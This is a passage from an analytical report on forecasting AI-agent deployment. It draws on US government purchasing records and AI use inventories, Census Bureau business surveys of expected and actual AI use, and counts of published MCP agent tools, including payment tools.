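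Forecasts based on start-ups would then have to be more accurate than simpler ones made by extrapolating current use in each setting or by asking businesses what they plan to do. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* found that businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have recently come close to the actual rate. The researchers should also record whether each agent came from a start-up, an established supplier or the customer's own staff, and when each began selling or building it. These records would show how often start-ups move first.

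The study should also run long enough to catch agents that organisations later withdraw. Census Bureau researchers proposed questions about self-checkout for the 2017 economic census, when it seemed that the machines would soon be everywhere, but some supermarket chains then removed theirs.

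## Do government purchasing records show where agents will be used next?

Government purchasing records show who plans to buy an agent, which forecasters have to guess from a start-up's records. A public body that wants an agent usually has to publish a description of the work before it chooses a supplier. The description can include the task, what the agent may do without approval and when it should be ready.

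A purchase typically has five stages. The public body may first publish a request for information, which asks suppliers what they could offer and commits nobody to a purchase. It then publishes a tender, which sets out the requirements and a deadline for bids. Next it awards the contract and usually announces the winner. The winner's product goes through a pilot and, if that succeeds, enters routine use. The first three stages usually leave a dated notice, but pilots and routine use often leave no record unless the government requires its agencies to list the AI they use.

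Nobody seems to have published averages for how long each stage of an AI purchase takes. Planning can start early, since US agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the financial year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The notices that follow give less warning, and the amount of warning varies greatly between purchases.

### A purchase that includes its own evaluation

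ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying for an agent and its evaluation together. On 13 January 2026, it published a tender, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)*, for an agent to look after, between clinic visits, patients who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. The agent would change appointments, manage prescription orders and alter existing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, and would do some of this autonomously.

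The tender also asked for a second, supervisory agent to check the first agent's outputs in real time and decide whether each can go ahead or needs a clinician's review. Few public sources are as explicit about autonomy as this tender, in which ARPA-H seeks to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve a model's outputs before anything happens to the patient.

Independent testing starts nine months into the programme with synthetic patients, and a second round starts at 21 months with real patients or people playing them. More than 85% of the agent's actions must be appropriate in the first year, with a serious error rate below 5%, and these targets tighten to 95% and 3% in the second year. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. Evaluation builders can use the targets to see what the buyer considers good enough, although a 3% rate of serious errors seems high for an agent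 that changes heart medication.

ARPA-H has since chosen three companies to build the heart-care agent and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will try out the systems, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently. The four-year programme will cost up to $62.7 million.

Bids were due on 1 April 2026, and development takes two years from the award. The health systems then spend 15 months comparing patients who have the agent with patients receiving usual care. If the programme keeps to its schedule, those studies can't start before April 2028 or finish before July 2029. The tender therefore came more than two years before the large patient studies and about three and a half years before any routine use that follows them.

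That is plenty of time to build an evaluation, but ordinary purchases are probably much faster. This programme has to develop the product and seek the regulator's permission, while a hospital can buy a finished scheduling agent. A private hospital could also start using a less ambitious heart-care agent long before 2028.

The programme may also reduce the need for an outside evaluation. ARPA-H wants its teams to agree on shared evaluation standards. If it publishes those standards along with the tests, an outside group that spent a year on its own heart-failure evaluation could duplicate work the government had already paid for. The group might do more good by adapting the published tests to another disease.

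### What the federal inventories contain

The US federal inventory of AI use cases is the fullest public record of pilots and routine use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, makes most agencies list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sorts these uses into four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. "Deployed" is fairly close to arrival in routine use. A use can appear in the inventory before there is a contract, because OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) counted a use as planned once an agency had allocated money or approved a plan to buy.

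The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 with no stage. Brookings puts the total 69% above the previous year's. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105%, because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Neither percentage is a good measure of how fast use grew. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to new reporting rules.

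Few entries seem to describe agents. According to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*, the Department of Health and Human Services listed several "agentic" uses among its 447 entries in 2025, and the whole government had listed only a handful the year before. One is a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports. Two others, still in pre-deployment, would help with public records requests and answer staff questions about ethics rules. These uses are fairly low-risk, so an evaluation builder looking for agents that can seriously harm someone would learn little from them.

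The government-wide summaries from AI Analytics and FedScoop don't give a total for agents. One should be easy to produce, because the 2025 form has a category for agentic AI, according to the DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial tool for searching the Department of Homeland Security's entries. The total could rise quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI entries at 11 agencies grew from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. But most of that growth came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that new technologies appear in the inventories late.

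Some agents won't have their own entry. OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including booking travel, managing help-desk tickets and implementing security controls on information systems. An agent could do any of these, and one that changes security settings could do a lot of damage. Agencies must still individually report any high-impact use, which OMB defines as one that serves as the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences.

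Agencies apply the high-impact label too differently for it to be a reliable list of high-stakes settings. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, gave it to 215 of its 367 entries, while Health and Human Services gave it to two of 447. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is extremely narrow. If a clerk signs off on each of an agent's decisions, an agency can argue that the agent isn't the principal basis for any of them, even if the clerk barely reviews them.

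The high-impact label does help to find missing tests. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk, which includes whether the agency tested the system before deployment. A blank field gives an evaluation builder a reason to ask about testing, though it doesn't prove that nobody ran a test.

### Do planned uses go live?

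An inventory helps predict where agents will be used only if the uses it lists as pre-deployment later become routine. No published study appears to have checked whether they do. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, but used the matches to compare risk labels, not to see which planned uses had been deployed.

A small version of the test is possible with the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises banks and helps set US monetary policy, because it gives each use a permanent number. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2024 has 50 entries, and its *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has 38. Matching the numbers shows what happened to the uses that were not yet in routine operation:

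| Stage in 2024 | Entries | Deployed by 2025 | Pilot in 2025 | Pre-deployment in 2025 | Missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 18 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Pilot | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

None of the 26 was listed as deployed a year later. The two uses that went live during 2025, a search engine for bank examiners and a virtual assistant for staff benefits, were not on the 2024 list.

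This result may slightly understate how many pre-deployment entries came into use, because five of the nine missing entries were common types of tool that the Board could have moved to its collective list. It also covers only one agency over one year, and none of the Board's 2025 entries were agents. Most of the Board's uses are for economic research and bank supervision, and it built nearly all of them itself, so they may not progress like products from a supplier. Still, too few entries came into use to justify treating "pre-deployment" as a forecast of use within a year without checking other agencies.

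Lead times calculated from the Board's dates can also mislead, because they cover only projects that reached implementation. In the 2024 list, 22 uses have both a start date and an implementation date. The median gap is about 12 months, and the gaps range from zero, for three uses, to 42 months. Of the 11 uses that stayed in pre-deployment, ten had started more than three years earlier, including a tool for balancing staff and workload that dates from January 2020. A forecaster who used the 12-month median would expect all of them far too soon.

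Veterans Affairs has more high-stakes uses, but only its totals are easy to compare. Its list grew from 227 entries to 367, while the number in active use rose only from 130 to 138, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The department retired 72 uses. One of these, a tool to find patient-safety problems in technical support tickets, went from "initiated" in one list to retired in the next. MeriTalk counts 136 of the department's current entries in pre-deployment. The totals don't show how many planned uses went live, because retirements offset new deployments, but they suggest that a long list of plans is weak evidence of imminent use.

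The listed stage can also be out of date. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed a translation tool as pre-deployment, then changed the entry to deployed in mid-2026, with a start date of June 2025. Officers had been using the tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public list showed it as deployed. An evaluation builder relying on the list would have thought there was still time to prepare.

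### Contracts, and records outside the United States

Contract databases give better dates than inventories but less information about the task. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contract descriptions for AI and found 1,743 contracts awarded between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion to them, and they could eventually be worth $91.8 billion.

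The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of the AI contracts, but OMB's inventory leaves it out, so there is no list of uses to match to its contracts. Health and Human Services had 134 contracts with a potential value of $138 million. Ranking fields by contract value would give healthcare almost no priority, even though Veterans Affairs alone lists 166 health and medical uses.

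The industry codes don't help much to show where agents will be used either, because they describe the supplier's business, as start-ups' sector codes do. This is why professional services and information account for 98% of the spending. Much of the potential value is also in framework contracts, which price each order separately. These may cover several years of "AI services" without naming a task, and the decision to use an agent for benefit claims, for example, may come in a later order that few outsiders read.

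The search term has also become unreliable. On 30 October 2026 the Federal Reserve Board replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", across its pages, including in the name of its inventory. If other agencies do the same in their contracts, a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss those contracts and falsely show a fall in purchases.

In Britain, public bodies publish larger tenders and awards on Find a Tender, and central government departments describe some of their automated tools in transparency records. The European Union publishes larger tenders from its member states in Tenders Electronic Daily. These sources let forecasters look for the same need in several countries, but there don't seem to be any counts of agents comparable with the American ones. Canada launched a register of government AI uses in 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government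 Is Ballooning*.

### Agents that arrive without a tender

Public records are most useful where the government does the work itself. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so its plans are evidence about hospital agents. The records are less useful for forecasting agents that approve refunds at commercial banks, because no public body in them does that work. Private buyers rarely have to publish anything, so a purchase as quick as Cigna's could happen without any public notice.

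Government agencies can also get agents without a new purchase. Veterans Affairs plans to add a clinical AI agent to its new health record system to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation and administrative tasks. It was already installing that system before it paused most of the rollout in April 2023. If the agent is added to the existing system, the department may not issue a tender for it. The benefits assistant at the Federal Reserve Board may have arrived similarly. Its entry lists "Benefits Manager" as both the vendor and the system, which suggests that a company already running staff benefits added an assistant. The assistant went live about ten weeks after the latest date in the 2024 list.

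Inventories and tenders are therefore useful to forecasters in different ways. The Veterans Affairs entry gives early notice of an agent that might never have its own tender, but it has too little detail to write a test from. The ARPA-H tender has enough detail to start writing test scenarios now, such as a patient whose blood pressure falls after the agent raises a dose. Few tenders are this specific, so reading them individually is likely to be more productive than counting them.

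OMB could make the inventories much more useful for forecasting by restoring information it used to collect. The 2024 form asked when each project started and linked uses to specific contracts, as the CIO Council's *AI in Action* describes. The 2025 form asks for only one date, the start of the pilot or of operation, and has no field for a contract number. Some agencies also leave out the permanent numbers used to trace entries from year to year. With project start dates, contract numbers and permanent entry numbers, researchers could follow each purchase from contract to routine use and measure the time between the two.

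## Do businesses predict their own use of AI correctly?

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks businesses, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), whether they use AI now and whether they expect to be using it in the next six months. Economists can compare the expected share with the actual share six months later. This is the most direct published test of a forecast of AI adoption, but the survey covers AI of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about whether businesses can foresee their use of agents.

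### How the survey works

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels. The bureau contacts one panel of roughly 200,000 every two weeks, so it reaches each business once every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10% for the 12 weeks from mid-November 2025, or about 117,000 businesses. The bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it can't adjust for AI users being more willing to reply than similar businesses that don't use AI.

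From September 2023, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions", so marketing and accounting now count. Reported use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Use had been growing by less than half a point a month, so real growth between the two surveys probably explains only about one of the seven points.

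The jump varied by sector. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A forecaster who joined the old and new figures would see a large rise in manufacturing, most of which did not happen.

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order on terminology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports use of 24.6% in the last survey with the old term and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents, but the expectations businesses reported in mid-2026 about "AI" will have to be compared with results about "SI".

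### Too high, then too low, then close

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares businesses' expectations of their AI use with their actual use six months later. TechInformed reports the main figures. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Use then briefly grew faster than businesses expected. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

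Highfill and Samuels think businesses may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but they want a longer data series before calling this a trend. Another possibility is that recent growth has been easier to predict.

*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that businesses' expectations came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. But 2 points is a wide margin when few businesses use AI and use grows slowly. Only about 3.5% of businesses used AI in September 2023, so even the overestimate that year was roughly half a point. During 2024, use rose by less than a point every six months, so a forecast could have been within 2 points and still have predicted a fall.

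The expected share also includes businesses that already use AI, most of which presumably plan to continue. About 17.5% of businesses were using it in late 2025, so only the extra 3 or 4 percentage points in the forecast test how well businesses predict their own use.

Individual businesses may also predict their own AI use much less accurately than the totals suggest, because their errors can cancel out. Suppose that 20 of 100 businesses expect to use AI. If ten of them do, along with 11 that did not expect to, the total is 21%, close to the forecast of 20%, even though half of the 20 were wrong. The Census Bureau contacts each business again after 24 weeks, so it could check this by comparing each business's forecast with its later answer. This matters because evaluation builders need to know which businesses will use AI as well as how many.

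Highfill and Samuels also tested whether businesses got what they wanted from AI. They compared the reasons early adopters gave for using it in 2016–2018 with later production data for each industry. Productivity grew faster in industries where expanding the range of goods or services was a stronger motive. Where automating workers' tasks was a strong motive, they found no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth, although these industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other firms. The data were too coarse to isolate the effect of AI, and AI in 2018 could do far less than today's agents. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a company's stated wish to automate a task as evidence that it will.

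### Expectations against two simple forecasts

The simplest forecast to compare with businesses' expectations is that the share using AI in six months will be the same as today. Another is that use will keep growing at its recent pace.

For 2023, a forecast of no change in AI use would have been almost as accurate as businesses' own expectations. It would have underestimated growth by 14 percentage points, while businesses overestimated it by at least 11. The survey had only just begun to ask about AI, so there was no past trend on which to base a forecast.

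The published figures allow rough comparisons for three later periods:

| Forecast made in | Businesses expected | No change | Recent trend continues | Actual use about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 9% | About 6% | About 7% | About 9% |
| Late 2025 | 20–22% | 17.5% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| Early 2026 | 20–23% | 19.0% | 21.8% | 23.9% |

The figures for early 2025 are based on the old wording. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts AI use at 4.6% at the beginning of 2024. Based on Allen's growth figures, it was about 5.7% that September, a rise of about 0.8 points every six months. At that pace, it would have been about 6.2% at the start of 2025 and 7.0% at the end of June. Businesses instead expected around 9%, and Allen found that use was in line with this by the end of June.

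The best evidence that businesses' expectations are useful for forecasting is that they rose before use sped up. Goldschlag points out that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Use didn't speed up until the beginning of 2025. Someone extending the trend in use would have missed the change until it was under way.

The four two-weekly rates of AI use that Kent Applied lists for November and December 2025 average 17.5%, and the four from 26 weeks later average 20.9%. Highfill and Samuels put the rate businesses expected at just over 20%, while Bonney and colleagues put it at 22%, based on a slightly longer period. Both figures are off by about one percentage point, whereas assuming no change would have been off by 3.4 points.

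The new wording makes the trend harder to calculate. Under the old wording, use rose from about 7% in the first quarter of 2025 to 10% in September, or about 2.6 points every six months. Adding this to 17.5% gives 20.1%, which is as accurate as the businesses' forecast. But a forecaster could also have assumed that use was growing by 36% every six months and forecast 23.8%, nearly 3 points too high. Businesses' expectations were useful here mainly for choosing between these two forecasts.

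In the four surveys to 5 April 2026, an average of 19.0% of businesses used AI. That share had risen by 1.5 points in the previous 14 weeks, and at the same rate (2.8 points per six months) it would have reached 21.8% after another 26 weeks. The actual average was 23.9%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the expected share stayed between 20% and 23% from December to May, so even the highest expectation was about a point too low. The expectations were more accurate than the trend only if they were above 21.8%.

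Businesses' expectations were more accurate than a forecast of no change in all three periods, but almost any forecast of growth would have been, because use kept rising. They were clearly more accurate than extrapolating the trend only once. A forecaster who already tracks current use should probably rely on the trend except when the gap between expected and current use starts to widen, as it did in August 2024.

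### Finance, professional services and sampling error

Results for single sectors are much less certain. Highfill and Samuels found that businesses in finance and insurance and in professional, scientific and technical services, already among the heaviest users of AI, still underestimated their growth in AI use in the latest comparison. Goldschlag reports that businesses in both sectors expected AI use to rise by only about 3 percentage points in the six months from November 2025, while those in education, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected a rise of 5 or 6.

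The competing forecasts can be close together, as they are for finance. Allen puts the sector's AI use at about 30% at the end of 2025, and its growth over the year to September at 9.3 percentage points, or about 4.7 points every six months. Assuming no change gives a forecast of 30%, businesses' own expectations give about 33%, and extending the trend gives 34.7%. The actual rate in early May was 33.9%, so the expectations were too low and the trend too high, each by less than a point.

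Sampling error makes it impossible to choose between the trend and the expectations in finance. Goldschlag puts the standard errors for sectors at about 1 to 3 points, for both current and expected use. Comparing a forecast with a result combines the two errors. If each is 2 points and they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and the 90% margin is 1.645 times that, or about ±4.7 points. The margin is ±2.3 points if the standard errors are 1 point, and ±7.0 if they are 3 points. Averaging six surveys would reduce the 4.7-point margin to about 1.9 points, which is still larger than the gap between the trend and the expectations. The Census Bureau did not find a statistically significant change in the finance sector's AI use between December and May.

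Healthcare has the same problem. In three consecutive surveys in January and February 2026, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI was 21.6%, 18.6% and 21.8%, according to Kent Applied. One in seven of the sector's AI users is very unlikely to have stopped for two weeks and then started again. A forecaster who compared only the February low with a later survey would greatly overestimate growth. Even an accurate forecast for the sector might be wrong for the facilities that a particular evaluation covers, because the sector includes child care and because nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

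### Large firms and business functions

The national rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, but when Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the figure was 32%. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. Allen cites an estimate, from a survey of executives, that 78% of the workforce is at firms that have adopted AI.

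Large firms' use has also been hard to extrapolate. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. When Willison updated the chart a year later, large firms' use under the broader wording had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. A forecaster who extrapolated the apparent decline would have told evaluation builders they had more time than they had.

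The sector figures may leave out many of the organisations that matter most for safety. If a business operates in more than one sector, the Census Bureau counts it in the national total but not in any sector's total. So a bank that owns a software company, or a hospital group that owns an insurer, would not appear under finance or healthcare. The survey also excludes railways, the central bank and public administration.

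Data on business functions are closer to what evaluation builders need. From November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau added questions about 15 functions, including customer service, finance and accounting, and purchasing. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. When employees used generative AI, it was mainly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). In most of this work, a person reads the output before it has any effect.

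The extra questions also covered which functions businesses expected to use AI for in the next six months. This is the closest the survey comes to a forecast by setting, but nobody can score it until the bureau asks about functions again. Businesses answered between 17 November and 8 February, but the bureau didn't publish the results until 23 April. By then, the six-month periods had only about three weeks to three and a half months left, which is probably too little time to build an evaluation. The bureau publishes answers to its regular two-weekly questions much faster. It finished collecting one set on 18 October 2026 and published it four days later.

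### Emails and payments count the same

The main limitation for evaluation builders is that the survey asks about AI use of any kind. A bank whose staff draft emails with a chatbot and a bank whose agent releases payments by itself would both answer yes. The current wording mentions "virtual SI agents for customer service", but only as one example of AI use, alongside others such as data analysis and forecasting. Fields rank differently by tool calls than by deployments, and the survey measures neither.

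This problem grows as AI use spreads. A bank that goes from drafting emails with AI to releasing payments with it answers yes to using AI both times, so the change that matters most for safety doesn't affect the figures. More than half of very large financial firms already report using AI, so they could make this change without appearing in the survey as new users. The answers about expected use have the same defect, because a bank that plans to give an agent control of payments can't report that plan.

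The extra questions of 2025–26 came slightly closer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asked whether AI had performed a task previously done by an employee or had only supplemented employees' work. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of users relied on AI solely to help with tasks. But AI can perform an employee's task and still need approval to act. For example, a chatbot may write the letters an employee used to write, while a manager reads each one before it goes out.

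Four questions could separate the cases. The table shows how three invented banks would answer them, with the present question at the top:

| In the last two weeks: | Staff draft emails with a chatbot | An agent enters payments and a clerk approves each one | An agent releases payments under $10,000 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this business use AI in any of its business functions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
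| Did an AI system send messages, change records, move money or operate equipment? | No | Yes, moved money | Yes, moved money |
| In which business functions? | – | Finance and accounting | Finance and accounting |
| Was this routine use or a trial? | – | Routine | Routine |
| Did a person approve each action before it took effect? | – | Always | Only above $10,000 |

The bureau would then ask the same four questions about the next six months. A business with several agents should answer separately for each kind of action. Otherwise, a bank might describe its well-supervised payments agent and leave out one that changes customers' addresses without any checks.

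Naming specific actions matters because general questions seem to miss a lot of use. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks about each. The St. Louis Fed used the relationship between narrow and broad AI use in Europe to estimate that about 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice what the BTOS found after it broadened its question. The BTOS's lack of a detailed list may explain part of that gap. If businesses overlook AI in general, many will probably overlook an agent that came with their accounting software.

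Companies can answer questions about approval, at least roughly. When KPMG (2026) asked about organisations' main way of limiting the risks of AI agents over the next six to 12 months, 52% chose having a person validate outputs without overseeing each action. That could mean checking every payment at the end of the day or skimming a weekly report, so the official question would have to be more precise. Some respondents also won't know the answer. About 10% to 11% already answer "do not know" when asked whether their business uses AI at all, and the person who fills in the survey at a large bank may not know what the refunds team lets its agent do.

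Rare uses would be hard to measure even with perfect questions. The bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate, so in a simple random sample it needs at least about four yes answers. If one in 1,000 finance firms has an agent that releases payments on its own, finding four would take about 4,000 responses from finance firms. The survey runs every two weeks and gets about 20,000 responses each time from all sectors together, of which finance might supply 1,000. Pooling six surveys, as the bureau did for its extra questions, would bring in about 6,000 finance responses and make the estimate just publishable, but would delay it by several months.

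The bureau may be open to such changes. In September 2026 it invited another round of public comments on revised AI questions, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). If it can add only one question, the most useful would be whether a person approves each action the AI takes, with "we don't use AI that takes actions" as a possible answer.

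## Do published agent tools give earlier warning?

An agent usually needs a tool to move money, such as a "send payment" function that passes an amount and a recipient to a payment company. Somebody has to write the tool before an agent can use it, so new tools might show what agents will do next. Tool descriptions also distinguish uses that business surveys combine, such as reading a bank balance and transferring money out of the account.

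Many developers offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. Developers post thousands of these servers on public websites, where researchers can read the descriptions without asking an AI company or a bank for data. For the study that treats new tools as early indicators, Stein collected more tools than anyone had before.

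### How Stein counted and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from the registry Smithery and two popular lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the descriptions and removed entries that were not servers. After dropping duplicates and servers without clearly described tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

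Claude sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. For example, a perception tool could read a hospital clinic's calendar, a reasoning tool could find a free slot that suits a patient, and an action tool could move the patient's appointment to that slot.

Claude also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET. The full list of 18,796 tasks was too long for Claude to read at once, so it chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within that field, then a single task. To estimate the stakes, Stein used an O\*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Occupations that score above 75 out of 100 count as high-stakes. Each tool gets the score of its matched occupation, so a tool that tidies an accountant's spreadsheet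 scores the same as one that files a tax return.

To check Claude's sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 servers or tools without seeing its answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of tools when choosing between perception, reasoning and action. When choosing the broad field of work, they agreed with it on 78% of servers and 74% of tools.

The 78% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 68% of the servers were for software and IT, and a person who gave that answer every time would have matched Claude about 68% of the time. The validators also often disagreed with one another about the field. Their Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.32 for a server's field, compared with 0.7 for the choice between perception, reasoning and action.

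Matches to categories narrower than the 12 broad fields are even less reliable, and two AI models agreed on fewer than 70% of them. Stein therefore reports mainly the 12 fields, which are much too broad to identify a setting. One of them combines business management, finance and customer service.

### What downloads measure

A published tool may have no users, so Stein used downloads as a proxy for use. The two main sites for distributing JavaScript and Python packages had monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers, about one in five.

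Download counts measure how often a tool is installed, rather than how much it is used. A developer who installs a payments server and never runs it adds one download, and so does a company that installs it once and sends 10,000 payments. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning could add one every day. The counts also exclude servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, and most office workers would probably get a tool through those connectors. Stein warns that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what organisations use routinely.

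The study also assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once. A server with 30 tools therefore counts 30 times as much per installation as a server with one, even if people installed it for a single tool.

Some tools may also be newer than their recorded dates. Stein dated each tool by when its server was created and read each server's description only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers that already existed and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer published a server in January 2025 and added a refund tool that August, the refund tool would be dated to January. This could make tools look like an earlier warning than they were.

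### More action, mostly through browsers

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

On the JavaScript site, 13 servers accounted for 79% of all downloads, so a few popular browser tools could have produced most of the rise. The rise therefore doesn't show that agents began acting in many new fields. Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, so anyone who counted tools without weighting them by downloads would conclude that agents mostly read things.

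Software and IT accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads, an even larger share than coding had in Anthropic's usage data. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of tools but only 5% of downloads.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception. Stein's summary for the institute lists financial services agents, accountants and financial managers as high-stakes occupations with more action tools than predicted by a curve fitted across all the occupations. But the curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many must be far from it, and being above it is weak evidence that finance is special. The growth of payment tools is more specific evidence.

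The counts for other high-stakes fields are small, even though they include tools that only read data. Healthcare had 186 servers with 1,642 tools, or about 1% of the total, and energy had 19 servers with 199 tools. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support the lower-stakes tasks in those occupations, so medical tools might process an image but not authorise a prescription. With only 19 energy servers, one programmer could double the count in a few months. Power companies also have good reasons not to publish the tools that control their equipment, so the low count is almost no evidence about what their agents can do.

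### The payments case

For payments, Stein had Claude rate each server on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the server lets an agent do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | Edit files |
| 1 | See information about payments | Read an account's transaction history |
| 2 | Ask for a payment without making it | Create a payment link for a customer |
| 3 | Pay through another company | Charge a card through Stripe or PayPal |
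| 4 | Pay directly | Send cryptocurrency from a wallet |

Human validators agreed with Claude's ratings 83% of the time. Stein describes the ratings as levels of autonomy, but they reflect what a server makes possible, not how closely anyone supervises it.

The number of payment servers grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein describes them as servers that can execute payments, but in the chart's caption they are servers with any payment tools, which would include those that only show an invoice. The number that can move money may therefore be lower.

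The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold over those 13 months, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to more than 177,000. The comparison is imperfect because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments grew about as fast as public tools overall. A forecaster who flagged every field with rapid growth in tools would have flagged nearly all of them.

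The types of payment tools are more informative than their total number. In an earlier analysis of more than 1,000 finance servers, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that a growing share of the new servers between December 2024 and July 2025 could carry out transactions and not just read or analyse data. The institute did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers said. Stein similarly found a trend towards tools for paying directly in cryptocurrency. These transfers worry regulators because they may get less oversight and can be hard to reverse, as there may be no bank to contact if an agent pays the wrong wallet.

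This helps evaluation builders even if they don't know when agents will arrive. A test for a level 3 server could include the payment company's own fraud checks, while a test for a level 4 server has to assume that the agent's mistake is final. The published descriptions also list the inputs a tool needs, such as an amount and a wallet address, which would help a builder imitate the tool realistically. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) combined O\*NET tasks with MCP servers to generate almost 5,000 test scenarios. These scenarios measure ability, not safety, but they show that tool listings can supply material for tests.

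The monitoring is part of a collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England, and the payments work was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Stein suggests the results could help regulators decide which firms to interview and what usage data to request, but gives no example of a decision that the monitoring changed.

### Tools compared with other ways of watching

Stein compares tool listings with three other ways to monitor agents. The ratings are simplified here:

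| | Public tools | Web scraping (news, jobs, company sites) | Interviews and surveys | Usage data from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives early notice | Yes | Yes | No, months or a year later | Partly, once use begins |
| Covers many uses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Shows who the users are | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap and easy to get | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

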